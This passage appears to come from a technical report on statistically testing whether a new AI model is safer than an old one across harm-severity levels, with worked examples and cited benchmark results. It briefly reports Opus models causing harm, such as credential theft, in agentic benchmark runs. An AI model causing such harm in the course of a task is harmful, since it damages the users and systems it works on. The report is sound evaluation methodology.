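*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces this formula to a 1965 work by Kish on survey sampling. With 500 prompts, 20 outputs per prompt and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 10,000 outputs carry as much information as 10,000/10.5, or about 950, independent ones. Generating 100 outputs per prompt raises this effective sample size only to 990, and it cannot exceed 500/ρ = 1,000 however many outputs each prompt gets. Spreading the original 10,000 outputs over 2,000 prompts, with five outputs each, gives the equivalent of 3,333 independent outputs.

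A ρ of 0.5 is realistic. Opus 4.8 caused harm in 19% of its runs on V3AST-Bench. It caused harm in all four runs on 103 of the 769 task–harness combinations, but would have done so on only about one if the runs had been independent. The counts imply a ρ of about 0.8.

Treating responses to the same prompt as independent can make results look far more precise than they are. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, initially did this with 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. The design effect was 5.15, so the responses were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones, and the confidence intervals should have been about 2.3 times as wide. The main findings held in a reanalysis by prompt.

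When two models share prompts, however, applying each model's own design effect overcorrects. *Who Gets Named* (2026) notes that shared prompts make comparisons between models more precise, so the usual correction would adjust in the wrong direction. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) instead uses the intraclass correlation of the difference between the models' scores.

New A's gap of 0.020 in the rate of any harm shows how much this matters. The table assumes ρ = 0.5 for each model. The last row also assumes a correlation of 0.9 between the two models' probabilities of harm on the same prompt.

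| Design, with 10,000 outputs per model | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 separate prompts for each model | 0.0040 | 4.9 |
| 500 prompts × 20 outputs, different prompts for each model | 0.0131 | 1.5 |
| 500 prompts × 20 outputs, same prompts for both | 0.0050 | 4.0 |

In the last row, the intraclass correlation of the difference is only 0.095, so the design effect is 2.8. Pairing recovers most of the precision lost by repeating prompts.

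A dominance test needs such a calculation at every severity level, and ρ can differ from level to level. The bootstrap avoids a separate formula for each level, provided the evaluator resamples whole prompts. For each prompt drawn, the evaluator includes all its outputs from both models, then recomputes both exceedance curves from the completed sample. Resampling single outputs would treat 20 answers to one prompt as 20 independent observations and make the intervals too narrow. If the evaluator instead resampled prompts separately for each model, the intervals would usually be too wide because the pairing would be lost. If some prompts are near-copies of one another, or one task appears under several harnesses, the evaluator should draw the whole group together.

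This assumes that the prompts are a sample from a larger population, and most people do want to know about more than the 500 prompts in the test. If the claim covers only those 500, differences between prompts add no uncertainty, and the evaluator can resample outputs within each prompt.

### Errors by model judges

A model judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. If p is the true harm rate, then

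observed rate = sensitivity × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p).

If the judge has the same error rates on both models, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by the difference between the judge's sensitivity and its false-positive rate. As long as the judge is better than chance, the safer model still has the lower expected rate, but the gap is smaller and takes a larger sample to detect. The effect is large for rare harms. Suppose a judge catches 90% of critical harms and wrongly flags 1% of other outputs. The observed rate of critical harm is then 1.09% for the old model and 1.18% for New B, an increase of 8% when the true rate has doubled.

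Errors in rating severity can produce false dominance even when the judge treats both models alike. Suppose the judge rates a quarter of serious harms as critical but scores everything else correctly. The old model has more serious harms to misrate, so its observed rate of critical harm rises from 0.1% to 0.325%, while New B's rises from 0.2% to 0.3%. New B then appears to dominate at every level.

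Even on a simple harmful-or-harmless scale, a judge can rank two models in the wrong order if its error rates differ between them. *SARSteer* (2025) compared a judge with human labels on 500 answers. The judge missed 3 of 186 unsafe answers but wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, about 14%. All 43 began with a clear refusal and went on to discuss the topic harmlessly, for example by explaining the danger. Suppose New A refuses in this way and the judge wrongly flags 14% of its safe answers, while the old model refuses curtly and the judge wrongly flags 2% of its safe answers. If the judge catches 98% of harmful answers from both models, it flags 11.6% of the old model's outputs and 20.7% of New A's, although New A is safer.

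Other judges tend to miss harm. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, found that three of its judges missed violations more often than they raised false alarms. One of them missed 14 to 20 violations for every false alarm when its instructions contained no worked examples. Another judge often refused to assess the worst cases, so the data lacks scores that a dominance test needs.

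Judges' errors also vary with the subject and the model being judged. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found judges better at spotting explicit violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four judges with 6,642 human labels on outputs from models under attack, and found them on average only slightly better than chance. For undisguised harmful requests, one judge's accuracy was 45% on Llama-3.1-8B's outputs and 58% on Gemma-27B's. These results are probably worse than a typical evaluation would give, because people labelled only outputs that another judge had already flagged, and all four judges date from 2024. Even so, a difference in judge accuracy between two models could bias a comparison of their harm scores.

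Asking the same judge to score the same output again adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that repeated verdicts were so similar that ten were equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, the formula can be solved for p:

p = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

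*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with the error rates estimated from outputs that people have labelled. But using the same error rates for both models can make the comparison less accurate than leaving the scores uncorrected. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but two judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower. Correcting with shared error rates widened these false gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points. Applying the same formula with separate error rates for each model gave intervals too wide to be useful. A more stable method correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead.

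The same arithmetic applies to harm, although these errors were about correctness. An evaluator should therefore have people label a sample of each model's outputs, including some that the judge passed as safe, without telling them which model wrote each one. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examined a judge that caught only about a fifth of known failure patterns, points out that without human labels, even a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate. A dominance test needs enough labels to estimate the errors at each severity level, which is hardest for critical harm because examples are rare.

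### Matched comparisons of released models

V3AST-Bench checks the consequences directly instead of using model judges, for instance by looking for stolen credentials in a server's records. Feng and colleagues compared Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 on 719 task–harness combinations whose harmless versions both models could complete reliably. In 227 combinations, Opus 4.6 caused harm in at least one of four runs and Opus 4.8 caused none. The reverse happened in seven. Both models caused harm in another 176, where the average share of harmful runs fell from 95.0% for Opus 4.6 to 76.6% for Opus 4.8.

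The share of combinations with any harm fell from 56% to 25%, and the improvement was widespread. Some of it may come from differences in settings. With Mini-SWE-agent, for example, Opus 4.8, unlike Opus 4.6, could reason at length before acting.

The benchmark records only whether the specified harm occurred, so its counts do not test dominance across severity levels. Writing junk files into a workspace counts the same as leaking credentials, so the benchmark would miss a pattern like New B's. The seven reversals do not refute dominance either, because dominance compares the two models' harm distributions over all tasks and allows the new model to do worse on some of them. Feng and colleagues call the comparison descriptive and report no significance test for it.

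Chen and colleagues did test their paired results, using McNemar's test. It looks only at prompts on which the two models differ. If b is the number on which only the first model causes harm and c the number on which only the second does, the test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c).

If the models are equally harmful overall, this statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. On 216 prompts only GPT-5 produced a malicious link, and on 91 only Gemini 2.5 Pro did, so χ² = (216 − 91)²/(216 + 91) = 50.9. This is strong evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lower rate on this benchmark. Because the score has only two values, there is only one rate to compare, so the result also establishes first-order dominance on the benchmark. On a scale with more levels, one such result would establish the ordering at only one level.

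The same formula gives 207 for the two Opus models. It assumes that pairs are independent, but the same task can appear under up to four harnesses. In the worst case, this would divide the statistic by four, to about 52, so chance is still not a plausible explanation for the fall in the overall rate.

As in SecureBio's tests, the comparison depends on whether content filters count as part of the system, which McNemar's test does not determine. Gemini 2.5 Pro's filter blocked 553 of the 1,377 prompts, and Chen and colleagues counted blocked prompts as harmless. When they kept only the 637 prompts that all seven models had completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced malicious links on 22.3% and GPT-5 on 25.6%. McNemar's statistic fell to 3.2, which is not significant.

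## Tests that look for a violation of dominance

McNemar's test covers only one severity level, so a dominance test needs a statistic that covers the gap between the exceedance curves at all severity levels. The oldest dominance tests take dominance as the null hypothesis and reject it if the new model's curve rises too far above the old one's. These tests can provide evidence against dominance but can't establish it.

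### The largest gap between the curves

With n outputs from the new model and m from the old one, the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is

K = √(nm/(n + m)) × the largest value, over all h, of P̂(H_new ≥ h) − P̂(H_old ≥ h),

where P̂ is the share of sampled outputs that score at least h. The square root makes results from samples of different sizes comparable, because chance gaps shrink as samples grow. Only the new model's worst level counts, so improvements at other levels can't offset it.

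The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test checks whether two distributions are equal. In 1989, McFadden adapted it to test for first- and second-order dominance, assuming that all observations were independent. Klecan, McFadden and McFadden relaxed that assumption in 1991, according to *Consistent Testing for Stochastic Dominance under General Sampling Schemes* (Linton, Maasoumi and Whang, 2003). Barrett and Donald then extended the test to every order of dominance and justified several ways of finding critical values by simulation and the bootstrap in *Consistent Tests for Stochastic Dominance* (2003).

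Finding a critical value is difficult because the null of dominance covers many situations. The new model might be far safer, slightly safer or exactly as harmful as the old one, and the test should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time in every case. False alarms are most likely when the two distributions are equal, because a real improvement at any harm level makes the new curve less likely to rise above the old one there by chance. Statisticians call equality the least favourable case. A critical value that limits false alarms to 5% in that case also limits them to 5% in every other case of dominance.

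If harm scores are continuous, so that no two outputs tie, the probability that K exceeds c in the least favourable case is close to exp(−2c²) in large samples. Setting this to 0.05 gives a critical value of √(ln 20 / 2) = 1.224.

New C causes more minor harms than the old model. If the evaluator again has 10,000 independent outputs from each model and the samples match the true probabilities, the largest rise is 0.110 − 0.100 = 0.010, at level 1. This gives K = √5,000 × 0.010 = 0.707, well below 1.224. The p-value, the probability of a statistic at least this large if the models were equally harmful, is exp(−1), or 0.37. Yet the gap at level 1 is 2.3 standard errors, which would be fairly strong evidence on its own.

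The two results disagree because the critical value 1.224 is too high for these data. With continuous scores, the largest chance gap tends to occur near the median. On the harm scale, about 90% of outputs score 0, so even the lowest harmful level is far out in the tail, where chance gaps are smaller. Using 1.224 keeps the false-alarm rate below 5%, but so far below that the test misses violations it could have found.

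### Bootstrap critical values

The bootstrap avoids this problem because it reuses the actual scores, including the zeros. Sekhon (2007), in *Kolmogorov-Smirnoff test*, notes that a bootstrap version of the test keeps the correct false-alarm rate even when scores tie. Barrett and Donald's methods all imitate the least favourable case. The pooled bootstrap does so by mixing the two samples:

1. Put all 20,000 scores into one pool.
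2. Draw two new samples of 10,000 from the pool, with replacement, and label one "new" and the other "old".
3. Compute K from these samples.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. The value that 5% of the results exceed is the critical value.

Any gap between the two drawn samples is due to chance, because both come from the same pool.

The recentred bootstrap keeps the models separate:

1. Draw 10,000 scores with replacement from the new model's sample and 10,000 from the old model's.
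2. At each severity level, compute the gap between the drawn samples and subtract the gap in the original data.
3. Multiply the largest remaining gap by √(nm/(n + m)).
4. Repeat, and take the critical value as before.

The subtraction removes any real difference between the models and leaves only the sampling noise.

With so few levels on the scale, we can calculate the results of both bootstraps. If the models are equally harmful and a share p of outputs reach a given level, the scaled gap at that level is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). A positive gap is a violation of dominance. The table sets p to the average of the two models' rates.

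| Severity level | New C: scaled gap | Standard deviation | New B: scaled gap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.307 | −2.828 | 0.271 |
| 2 | −0.707 | 0.184 | −1.414 | 0.171 |
| 3 | −0.283 | 0.089 | −0.283 | 0.089 |
| 4 | −0.035 | 0.027 | 0.071 | 0.039 |

If level 1 were the only level, C's critical value would be 1.645 × 0.307 = 0.504. The gap at level 2 occasionally exceeds that value when the gap at level 1 does not, which raises the critical value to 0.508. Levels 3 and 4 have almost no effect. C's statistic of 0.707 is above 0.508, so the evaluator rejects dominance, with a p-value of about 0.011 instead of 0.37.

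The earlier test, which uses a threshold of 2.24 standard errors at every level, also narrowly rejected dominance for C. The bootstrap requires only 1.66 standard errors at level 1, but it loses nearly all its power at the top of the scale, where a scaled gap of 0.508 would be about 19 standard errors. Tail-weighted versions of the statistic reduce this imbalance.

The same bootstraps work at second order if the evaluator replaces the exceedance probabilities with expected excesses. C's expected excesses are all lower than the old model's, so C does not violate second-order dominance, and the test rejects only first-order dominance.

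When both models answer the same prompts, the pooled bootstrap fails because mixing the scores destroys the pairing. The recentred bootstrap still works if the evaluator resamples whole prompts. With 20 answers to each of 500 prompts and the correlations assumed earlier, C's gap of 0.010 would be 1.9 standard errors instead of 2.3 if the models shared the prompts, and 0.7 if they did not.

Linton, Maasoumi and Whang proposed subsampling as another way to deal with dependent data. The evaluator recomputes the statistic on many smaller subsets of the data, without assuming that the two distributions are equal. Subsampling works poorly for rare harms because the subsets are so small. A common rule of thumb sets the subset size between the 0.5 and 0.7 power of the sample size, or 100 to about 630 for 10,000 outputs. On average, a subset of that size contains less than one critical harm from the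 old model.

### Levels where the new model is clearly better

A critical value calculated as if the models were equal at every level can be too high to detect a real violation. New B doubles the rate of critical harm, but its scaled gap at level 4 is only 0.071, while the critical value is about 0.45. Even 100,000 outputs per model would raise the statistic only to 0.22. Nearly all of the critical value comes from chance gaps at levels 1 and 2, where B is far safer than the old model, by 10 and 8 standard errors. Chance could hardly produce a violation at those levels, so they raise the critical value without adding any real risk of a false alarm.

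The levels that matter form the contact set, where the two true curves coincide. Suppose a variant of B has the same rate of critical harm as the old model and lower rates of all other harm. This variant dominates the old model, and the curves touch only at level 4. In large samples, a false alarm could come only from level 4, where the scaled gap has a standard deviation of 0.03. A critical value of 0.05 would hold the false-alarm rate at 5%. A critical value of 0.45 would make that rate practically zero, but it would also make a model like B harder to detect.

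Linton, Song and Whang (2008), in *Bootstrap Tests of Stochastic Dominance with Asymptotic Similarity on the Boundary*, proved that the behaviour of dominance statistics in large samples depends only on the contact set. They therefore estimate this set from the data and use the bootstrap only on the levels in it. Their statistic for first-order dominance squares the new curve's excess over the old one at each point, adds the squares up along the scale and multiplies by the number of outputs per model. The procedure is as follows:

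1. Compute the statistic from the original data.
2. Keep the levels where the two sample curves differ by less than a chosen threshold. If no level qualifies, keep them all.
3. Draw new samples and subtract the original gaps, as in the recentred bootstrap.
4. Compute the statistic from the drawn samples on the levels kept in step 2.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 to find the critical value.

The threshold has to shrink as the sample grows, but more slowly than the sampling error does. If it is too small, the evaluator drops levels where the true curves touch, and false alarms become too common. A threshold that is too large keeps irrelevant levels in the test, which reduces its power.

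Donald and Hsu's *Improving the Power of Tests of Stochastic Dominance* (2016) solves the same problem while keeping the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. Their method is called selective recentring. The evaluator first removes the observed gaps from the bootstrap samples, as usual, then puts the observed improvement back at harm levels where it exceeded a set threshold. Random variation in the bootstrap samples must then exceed that improvement to produce a violation at those levels, so they rarely affect the critical value.

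For two samples of 10,000, their recommended threshold is a scaled improvement of 0.1 × √(ln ln 20,000) = 0.15. B's scaled improvements at levels 1, 2 and 3 are 2.83, 1.41 and 0.28, so all three are put back. Only level 4 still affects the critical value, which falls from 0.45 to 1.645 × 0.039 = 0.064. B's statistic of 0.071 exceeds this, so the evaluator now rejects dominance on the same data. The violation is the rise in critical harm.

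This evidence is still thin because it rests on 20 critical harms from B and 10 from the old model. An exact calculation gives a 4.9% chance that at least 20 of 30 such harms would come from B if the models were equally harmful. In a real study, a few more or fewer harms would change the verdict. For C, selective recentring lowers the critical value only from 0.508 to 0.504, because the violation is at the level with the largest chance gaps.

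The contact-set method can give a different answer for B. With the default settings in Lee and Whang's software, the threshold for 10,000 outputs is a difference in probability of 0.0167. B's improvement in serious harm is only 0.004, so level 3 stays in the estimated contact set although the improvement is more than three standard errors. B's statistic is then 0.01 and the critical value is above 0.04, so the test does not reject. A single threshold for the whole scale is too large for rare harms, whose probabilities can't differ by much.

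The result can depend on the method and its threshold, so the developer should choose both before seeing the scores. Otherwise, when the null hypothesis is dominance, a developer who wants a favourable result would be tempted to report the least powerful test.

*Empirical Likelihood Tests for Pairwise Stochastic Dominance* (Arvanitis, McGee and Post, 2026) introduces a newer test for second-order dominance. The test measures how far the evaluator would have to reweight the observations before the sample satisfied dominance, which accounts for the noise at each threshold and the correlation between thresholds. In theory, it has the same power as the older tests against small violations when the two excess curves touch at one threshold, and it can have more when they touch at several. In simulations of investment returns, its false-alarm rate was accurate and its power was high compared with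 subsampling and the contact-set test. Nobody has shown whether that advantage holds for harm scores that are mostly zero.

### A rank-based test for matched pairs

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic uses only the largest violation. A smaller violation that extends over much of the distribution can also be strong evidence against dominance, and the one-sided Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney statistic is designed to detect it. Schmid and Trede (1996) studied this statistic for independent samples. Beare and Clarke (2022), in *Modified Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney tests of stochastic dominance*, extended the test to matched pairs, such as two models' answers to the same prompt.

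To calculate it, the evaluator sorts the new model's n scores from lowest to highest, x₁ to xₙ. For each one, F̂_old(xᵢ) is the share of the old model's outputs that score no higher than xᵢ. The statistic is

S = √(nm/(n + m)) × (1/n) × the sum over i of max(F̂_old(xᵢ) − i/n, 0).

If there are no ties, i/n is the share of the new model's outputs that score no higher than xᵢ. If the new model is safer, more of its outputs have low scores, so F̂_old(xᵢ) should not exceed i/n. S adds up the amounts by which it does. On a plot of F̂_old(xᵢ) against i/n, S is proportional to the area below the curve and above the diagonal.

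For large independent samples of continuous scores, Schmid and Trede give critical values of 0.39 for a 10% test, 0.48 for a 5% test and 0.68 for a 1% test. These values are wrong for matched pairs because the variability of S then depends on how strongly the paired scores are related. Beare and Clarke's bootstrap draws prompts with replacement, keeps both scores for each prompt and subtracts the original curve from the resampled one. A modified version also leaves out points where the original curve is below the diagonal by more than τ standard deviations. This cutoff serves the same purpose as the contact-set threshold but adjusts for how noisy each point is.

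Beare and Clarke tested both versions in 100,000 simulated datasets per setting, with 1,000 bootstrap samples each. The table shows how often the tests wrongly rejected dominance when the two distributions were equal, against a target of 5%.

| Design | Standard bootstrap | Modified, τ = 0.75 | Donald and Hsu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples, 100 each | 4.3% | 4.5% | 6.3% |
| Independent samples, 1,000 each | 4.2% | 4.4% | 5.4% |
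| 100 pairs, correlation 0.75 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 6.2% |
| 1,000 pairs, correlation 0.75 | 3.9% | 5.0% | 5.5% |

The standard bootstrap is too conservative for small samples of strongly related pairs, and the modification partly corrects this. A smaller τ can correct too much. At τ = 0.5, the false-alarm rate for 1,000 strongly related pairs was 6.0%.

They also measured power with 500 observations from each distribution. When the violation extended over the whole distribution, the modification made no difference, since there was nothing to leave out. When the curves crossed, as B's and C's each do with the old model's, the modified test detected the violation much more often than the standard one. All the tests gained power as the correlation within pairs rose. With independent samples, Donald and Hsu's test was slightly better at detecting violations when the curves crossed, but this advantage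 disappeared when the pairs were strongly correlated.

The choice of test can matter a lot with real data. One comparison used the incomes of 8,526 Canadian families from 1978 and 9,470 from 1986. For the hypothesis that after-tax incomes in 1986 dominated those in 1978, the standard rank test gave a p-value of 0.064 and the modified one 0.013. Barrett and Donald's test gave 0.0049 and Donald and Hsu's 0.0044, so the largest gap was stronger evidence against dominance here than the total area.

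The contact-set test gave 0.031 on the same incomes, but 0.087 after Beare and Clarke squared every income. Squaring leaves the order of the families unchanged, so it can't affect first-order dominance. It affects the contact-set statistic because that statistic adds up violations along the income scale, and squaring stretches the scale at the top. Beare and Clarke warn that someone could exploit this to get the result they want. A developer could do this on a harm scale by changing the numbers assigned to the severity levels. The rank test and both Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests avoid this problem because they depend only on the order of the scores.

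The rank test has its own serious drawback for harm scores, because its theory assumes there are no large groups of ties like those a five-point scale produces. Suppose the new model has the same harm distribution as the old one. For the new model's first zero, F̂_old is 0.90 while i/n is almost 0, and the formula counts the difference as a violation. With 10,000 outputs from each model, S is about 29, far above the critical value of 0.48.

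Ordering tied outputs randomly fixes this and leaves dominance unchanged, but it adds noise. For C, the scaled area between the true curve and the diagonal is then 0.33, below the critical value of 0.48, so the test has little chance of detecting a violation that the bootstrapped Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds. The rank test is better suited to scores with few ties, such as money lost.

### Why the ordinary Wilcoxon test is not enough

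The ordinary Wilcoxon (Mann–Whitney) test, available in every statistics package, doesn't test dominance. It estimates how often a random output from one model scores higher than a random output from the other. On the plot, it subtracts the area below the diagonal from the area above, so an improvement at one level can cancel a deterioration at another. The one-sided statistic S includes only the area above the diagonal.

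B would do very well on the ordinary test despite its extra critical harms. If we pick one output at random from each model, the old model's is more harmful 9.6% of the time, B's is more harmful 5.5% of the time, and the scores are otherwise equal. With 10,000 outputs per model, B's advantage is more than ten standard errors. The paired version, the signed-rank test, has the same weakness because it also lets gains and losses offset each other.

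### Software

Lee and Whang's package PySDTest runs in Python and, through a companion command, in Stata. It covers Barrett and Donald's bootstrap, subsampling, the contact-set test and selective recentring, but not Beare and Clarke's rank test. Schaub's *Estimating Consistent Tests for Stochastic Dominance* provides Barrett and Donald's tests for first- and second-order dominance in R.

PySDTest treats higher values as better, so the evaluator should negate every harm score and enter the new model as the first sample. The null hypothesis is then that the new model is safer under first- or second-order dominance. `test_sd` runs the recentred bootstrap, `test_sd_contact` runs the contact-set test, and `test_sd_SR` runs selective recentring.

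The default of 200 bootstrap samples is too few for a close decision. A p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so two runs on the same data could easily lead to opposite conclusions. With 10,000 bootstrap samples, the standard error is about 0.2 points. The package also compares the curves at only 100 evenly spaced points by default. That is enough for a five-point scale, but on a continuous scale with a few extreme scores, the points could miss most of the range where typical outputs lie.

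The `paired_bootstrap` option handles only one output per prompt from each model. If there are several outputs per prompt, the evaluator has to write the step that resamples whole prompts, but can still use the package's function to compute the curves.

Any test is also worth running first on two samples from the same model. Lee and Whang's examples use two sets of 500 random numbers from the same normal distribution. On these, Barrett and Donald's test gives a p-value of 0.86, with a critical value of 1.20, close to the theoretical 1.224. Subsampling, the contact-set test and selective recentring also find no violation. But the printed output for another option, the numerical delta method, shows a statistic of 3.19 against a critical value of 0.98, which rejects dominance with a p-value of zero. A developer who got this result from comparing a model with itself would know not to rely on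 that option.

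## Tests that can establish dominance over a stated range

The tests described so far can show that a new model is worse at some severity level, but a developer usually wants to show that it is better at every level. To show this, the evaluator has to take nondominance as the null hypothesis and reject it.

### The minimum t test

The standard procedure comes from Kaur, Prakasa Rao and Singh (1994), in *Testing for Second-Order Stochastic Dominance of Two Distributions*. They tested second-order dominance between two fixed points on the scale, and Davidson and Duclos adapted the test to first-order dominance. At each severity level h in the range, the evaluator computes

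t(h) = [P̂(H_old ≥ h) − P̂(H_new ≥ h)] / (standard error of the gap).

A positive t(h) favours the new model at harm level h. The test statistic is the smallest t(h) in the range. If it exceeds 1.645, the one-sided 5% critical value of the normal distribution, the evaluator concludes that the new model dominates over that range. Every level must show a significant improvement by itself, so a large improvement at one level can't make up for a non-significant one at another.

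The table applies the test to New A, with 10,000 independent outputs from each model and samples that match the true probabilities.

| Severity level | Old: outputs at or above | New A: outputs at or above | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (minor) | 1,000 | 800 | 4.9 |
| 2 (moderate) | 400 | 280 | 4.7 |
| 3 (serious) | 100 | 60 | 3.2 |
| 4 (critical) | 10 | 5 | 1.3 |

Over levels 1 to 3, the smallest value is 3.2, so the evaluator establishes dominance there, with a p-value below 0.001. Over the whole scale, the smallest value is 1.3, so the evaluator can't reject nondominance. A has halved the rate of critical harm, but 15 critical harms are too few to establish that reduction statistically.

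The critical value stays at 1.645 however many levels the range contains, because a false claim of dominance requires at least one level with no real improvement to pass its own 5% test. Statisticians call this the intersection–union principle. The null hypothesis is a union of ways to fail (at level 1, or at level 2, and so on), and the evaluator rejects it only if the test at every level is significant. *More Powerful Tests for the Sign Testing Problem* (Saikali and Berger, 1998) gives the example of a product that must meet several standards to be acceptable.

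The rule limits false claims of dominance well, but it also makes true dominance hard to establish. Davidson and Duclos proved that the false-alarm rate approaches 5% in large samples if the true curves touch at exactly one level and the new model is better at all the others. In other cases of nondominance the rate is no higher, and it can be far lower. When they simulated two identical distributions, none of the trials led to a finding of dominance.

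To test for second-order dominance, the evaluator uses expected excesses instead of exceedance probabilities. New A's t values for the excess over 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 5.5, 4.8, 3.2 and 1.3. The last value is the same as before because the expected excess over 3 is the probability of critical harm. Switching to second-order dominance therefore doesn't help when the evidence is weak at the top of the scale.

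### Why no test can cover a whole continuous scale

Suppose that the harm score is the amount of money lost and that no two outputs tie. The evaluator has n outputs from the old model, and the new model looks better at every level in the sample. The highest score of all must then come from the old model, since otherwise the new model's curve would be the higher one at that point. At that score, one of the old model's n outputs reaches the level and none of the new model's do. The gap is 1/n. The new model's estimated rate is zero and adds nothing to the standard error, so

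t = (1/n) / √[(1/n)(1 − 1/n)/n] = √[n/(n − 1)] ≈ 1 + 1/(2n).

With 100 outputs t is 1.005, and with a million it is even closer to 1. The smallest t can't exceed this, so it never reaches 1.645. Collecting more data may raise the highest observed score, but there is still only one output at that score. Davidson and Duclos made this calculation for the lowest income in a sample. Harm scores have the same problem at both ends, because just above the lowest score the two samples again differ by a single output.

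On a continuous scale, no valid 5% test of nondominance has more power than ignoring the data and declaring dominance at random 5% of the time. *Models for the assessment of treatment improvement* (Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues, 2016) shows this for two samples, extending a 1988 result by the statistician Roger Berger.

To see why, suppose a new model dominates the old one, and we alter it so that one in a billion of its outputs causes a loss so large that the old model reaches it even less often. On a continuous scale, such a level of loss always exists. The altered model no longer dominates, so a valid test may declare dominance for it at most 5% of the time. But in a sample of 10,000 outputs, the chance of seeing an altered output is about 1 in 100,000. The two versions almost always produce the same data, so the test can declare dominance for the unaltered model at most 5.001%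 of the time. Making the alteration rarer brings this limit as close to 5% as we like.

When severity is continuous, no amount of testing can show that a model is safer at every severity, so the developer has to state the range of severities the claim covers.

### Enough cases in the top category

The impossibility result does not apply to a scale with a few fixed levels, because many outputs can share the top score. To cancel New A's advantage at level 4, we would have to make another 0.05% of its outputs critical. That would double its critical harms, and we could detect that change with a large enough sample.

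The top category still has to contain enough cases. When harm at some level is rare and both samples are the same size,

t(h) ≈ (a − b) / √(a + b),

where a and b are the numbers of outputs from the old and new models that reach the level. The total number of outputs drops out of the formula. The highest score on a continuous scale is the case a = 1 and b = 0, which gives t = 1.

The next table shows exact p-values for cases where the new model halves the number of critical harms. The p-value is the probability that at least this many of the critical harms would come from the old model if each harm were equally likely to come from either model.

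| Critical harms, old | Critical harms, new | t | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.3 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.8 | 0.049 |
| 40 | 20 | 2.6 | 0.007 |

With small counts, the t statistic makes the evidence look stronger than it is. For 10 harms against 5, the normal distribution gives a p-value of 0.10, but the exact value is 0.15. Three critical harms from the old model and none from the new one give t = 1.73, which passes, but the exact p-value is one in eight, the chance that a fair coin lands heads three times in a row. If the new model produces no critical harms, the old model must produce at least five before the exact p-value falls below 5%. The evaluator should use the exact test at levels with few cases. Every level must still pass, and the overall p-value is the largest one in the range.

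A developer with continuous scores can create a top category by capping them, for example by counting every loss above $1 million as "$1 million or more". Davidson and Duclos point out that a test can then reject nondominance if enough observations fall in that category. Raising the cap leaves fewer observations in the category and makes dominance harder to establish, until it becomes impossible again.

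### Restricted dominance

Davidson and Duclos conclude that dominance over a stated range, which they call restricted dominance, is often the only kind that data can establish. It implies nothing about levels outside the range.

Restricting the range also weakens the guarantee about expected damage. The formula for first-order dominance multiplies each exceedance probability by the extra damage at that step of the scale. If the evaluator has established dominance only for levels 1 to 3, this guarantees lower expected damage only for damage functions whose last step, from serious to critical, is zero, meaning they treat critical harm as no worse than serious harm.

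Davidson and Duclos defend a similar assumption about poverty. They argue that people below some very low income are all so deprived that their exact incomes may not matter to an assessment of social welfare. They accept that this is ethically controversial but consider it statistically unavoidable. The argument is harder to apply to AI harms, because few people would say that an error that kills a thousand people is no worse than one that kills a single person. A claim of dominance over a limited range of harm therefore needs separate information about harms above that range.

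With 10,000 outputs per model, the same restricted claim of dominance over levels 1 to 3 can be made for New B as for A, but their confidence limits at level 4 differ. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the increase in critical harms is about 1.4 per 10,000 outputs for A and 19 per 10,000 for B. These limits are rough because the counts are small, but a developer who claims dominance up to serious harm should report them alongside the claim.

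### Who should set the upper limit

An evaluator can fix the range in advance or use the data to find the longest range over which the test rejects nondominance. Davidson and Duclos compare the second approach to finding a confidence limit. The evaluator keeps one end of the range fixed and moves the other outwards until the test no longer rejects nondominance. If the range starts at level 1, A's dominance extends to level 3 with 10,000 outputs per model and would extend to level 4 with 100,000.

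They applied the method to survey data on the incomes of 25,000 British and 49,600 American households. At the 5% level, they could conclude that poverty was lower in the United Kingdom for every poverty line from $1,550 to $5,577 a year per adult equivalent. Even with samples this large, the conclusion covered only a limited range of incomes.

An evaluator who fixes the starting level beforehand can search for the limit in this way without correcting for multiple tests. Any false claim must include the first level at which the new model is not better, and that level passes its own test at most 5% of the time. This limit on false claims no longer holds if the evaluator can move both ends of the range. For example, if the two models are equally harmful at all four levels, an evaluator who looks for any stretch of the scale that passes has four chances of a false result, and the overall risk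 can be well above 5%.

The evaluator could also start at the most severe level and work down. This order suits a regulator who cares most about critical harm, but a small sample makes failure at the first level more likely. With 10,000 outputs, A would fail at level 4, and the test would not establish dominance over any range.

The longest range that passes the test may be shorter than the range the decision requires. Davidson and Duclos distinguish the two, since the first depends on the sample size and the second on ethical judgements, attitudes to risk or regulation. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues object that the choice of range is "somewhat arbitrary". The choice can be less arbitrary in a release decision, because a regulator can specify the severity that a safety claim has to cover.

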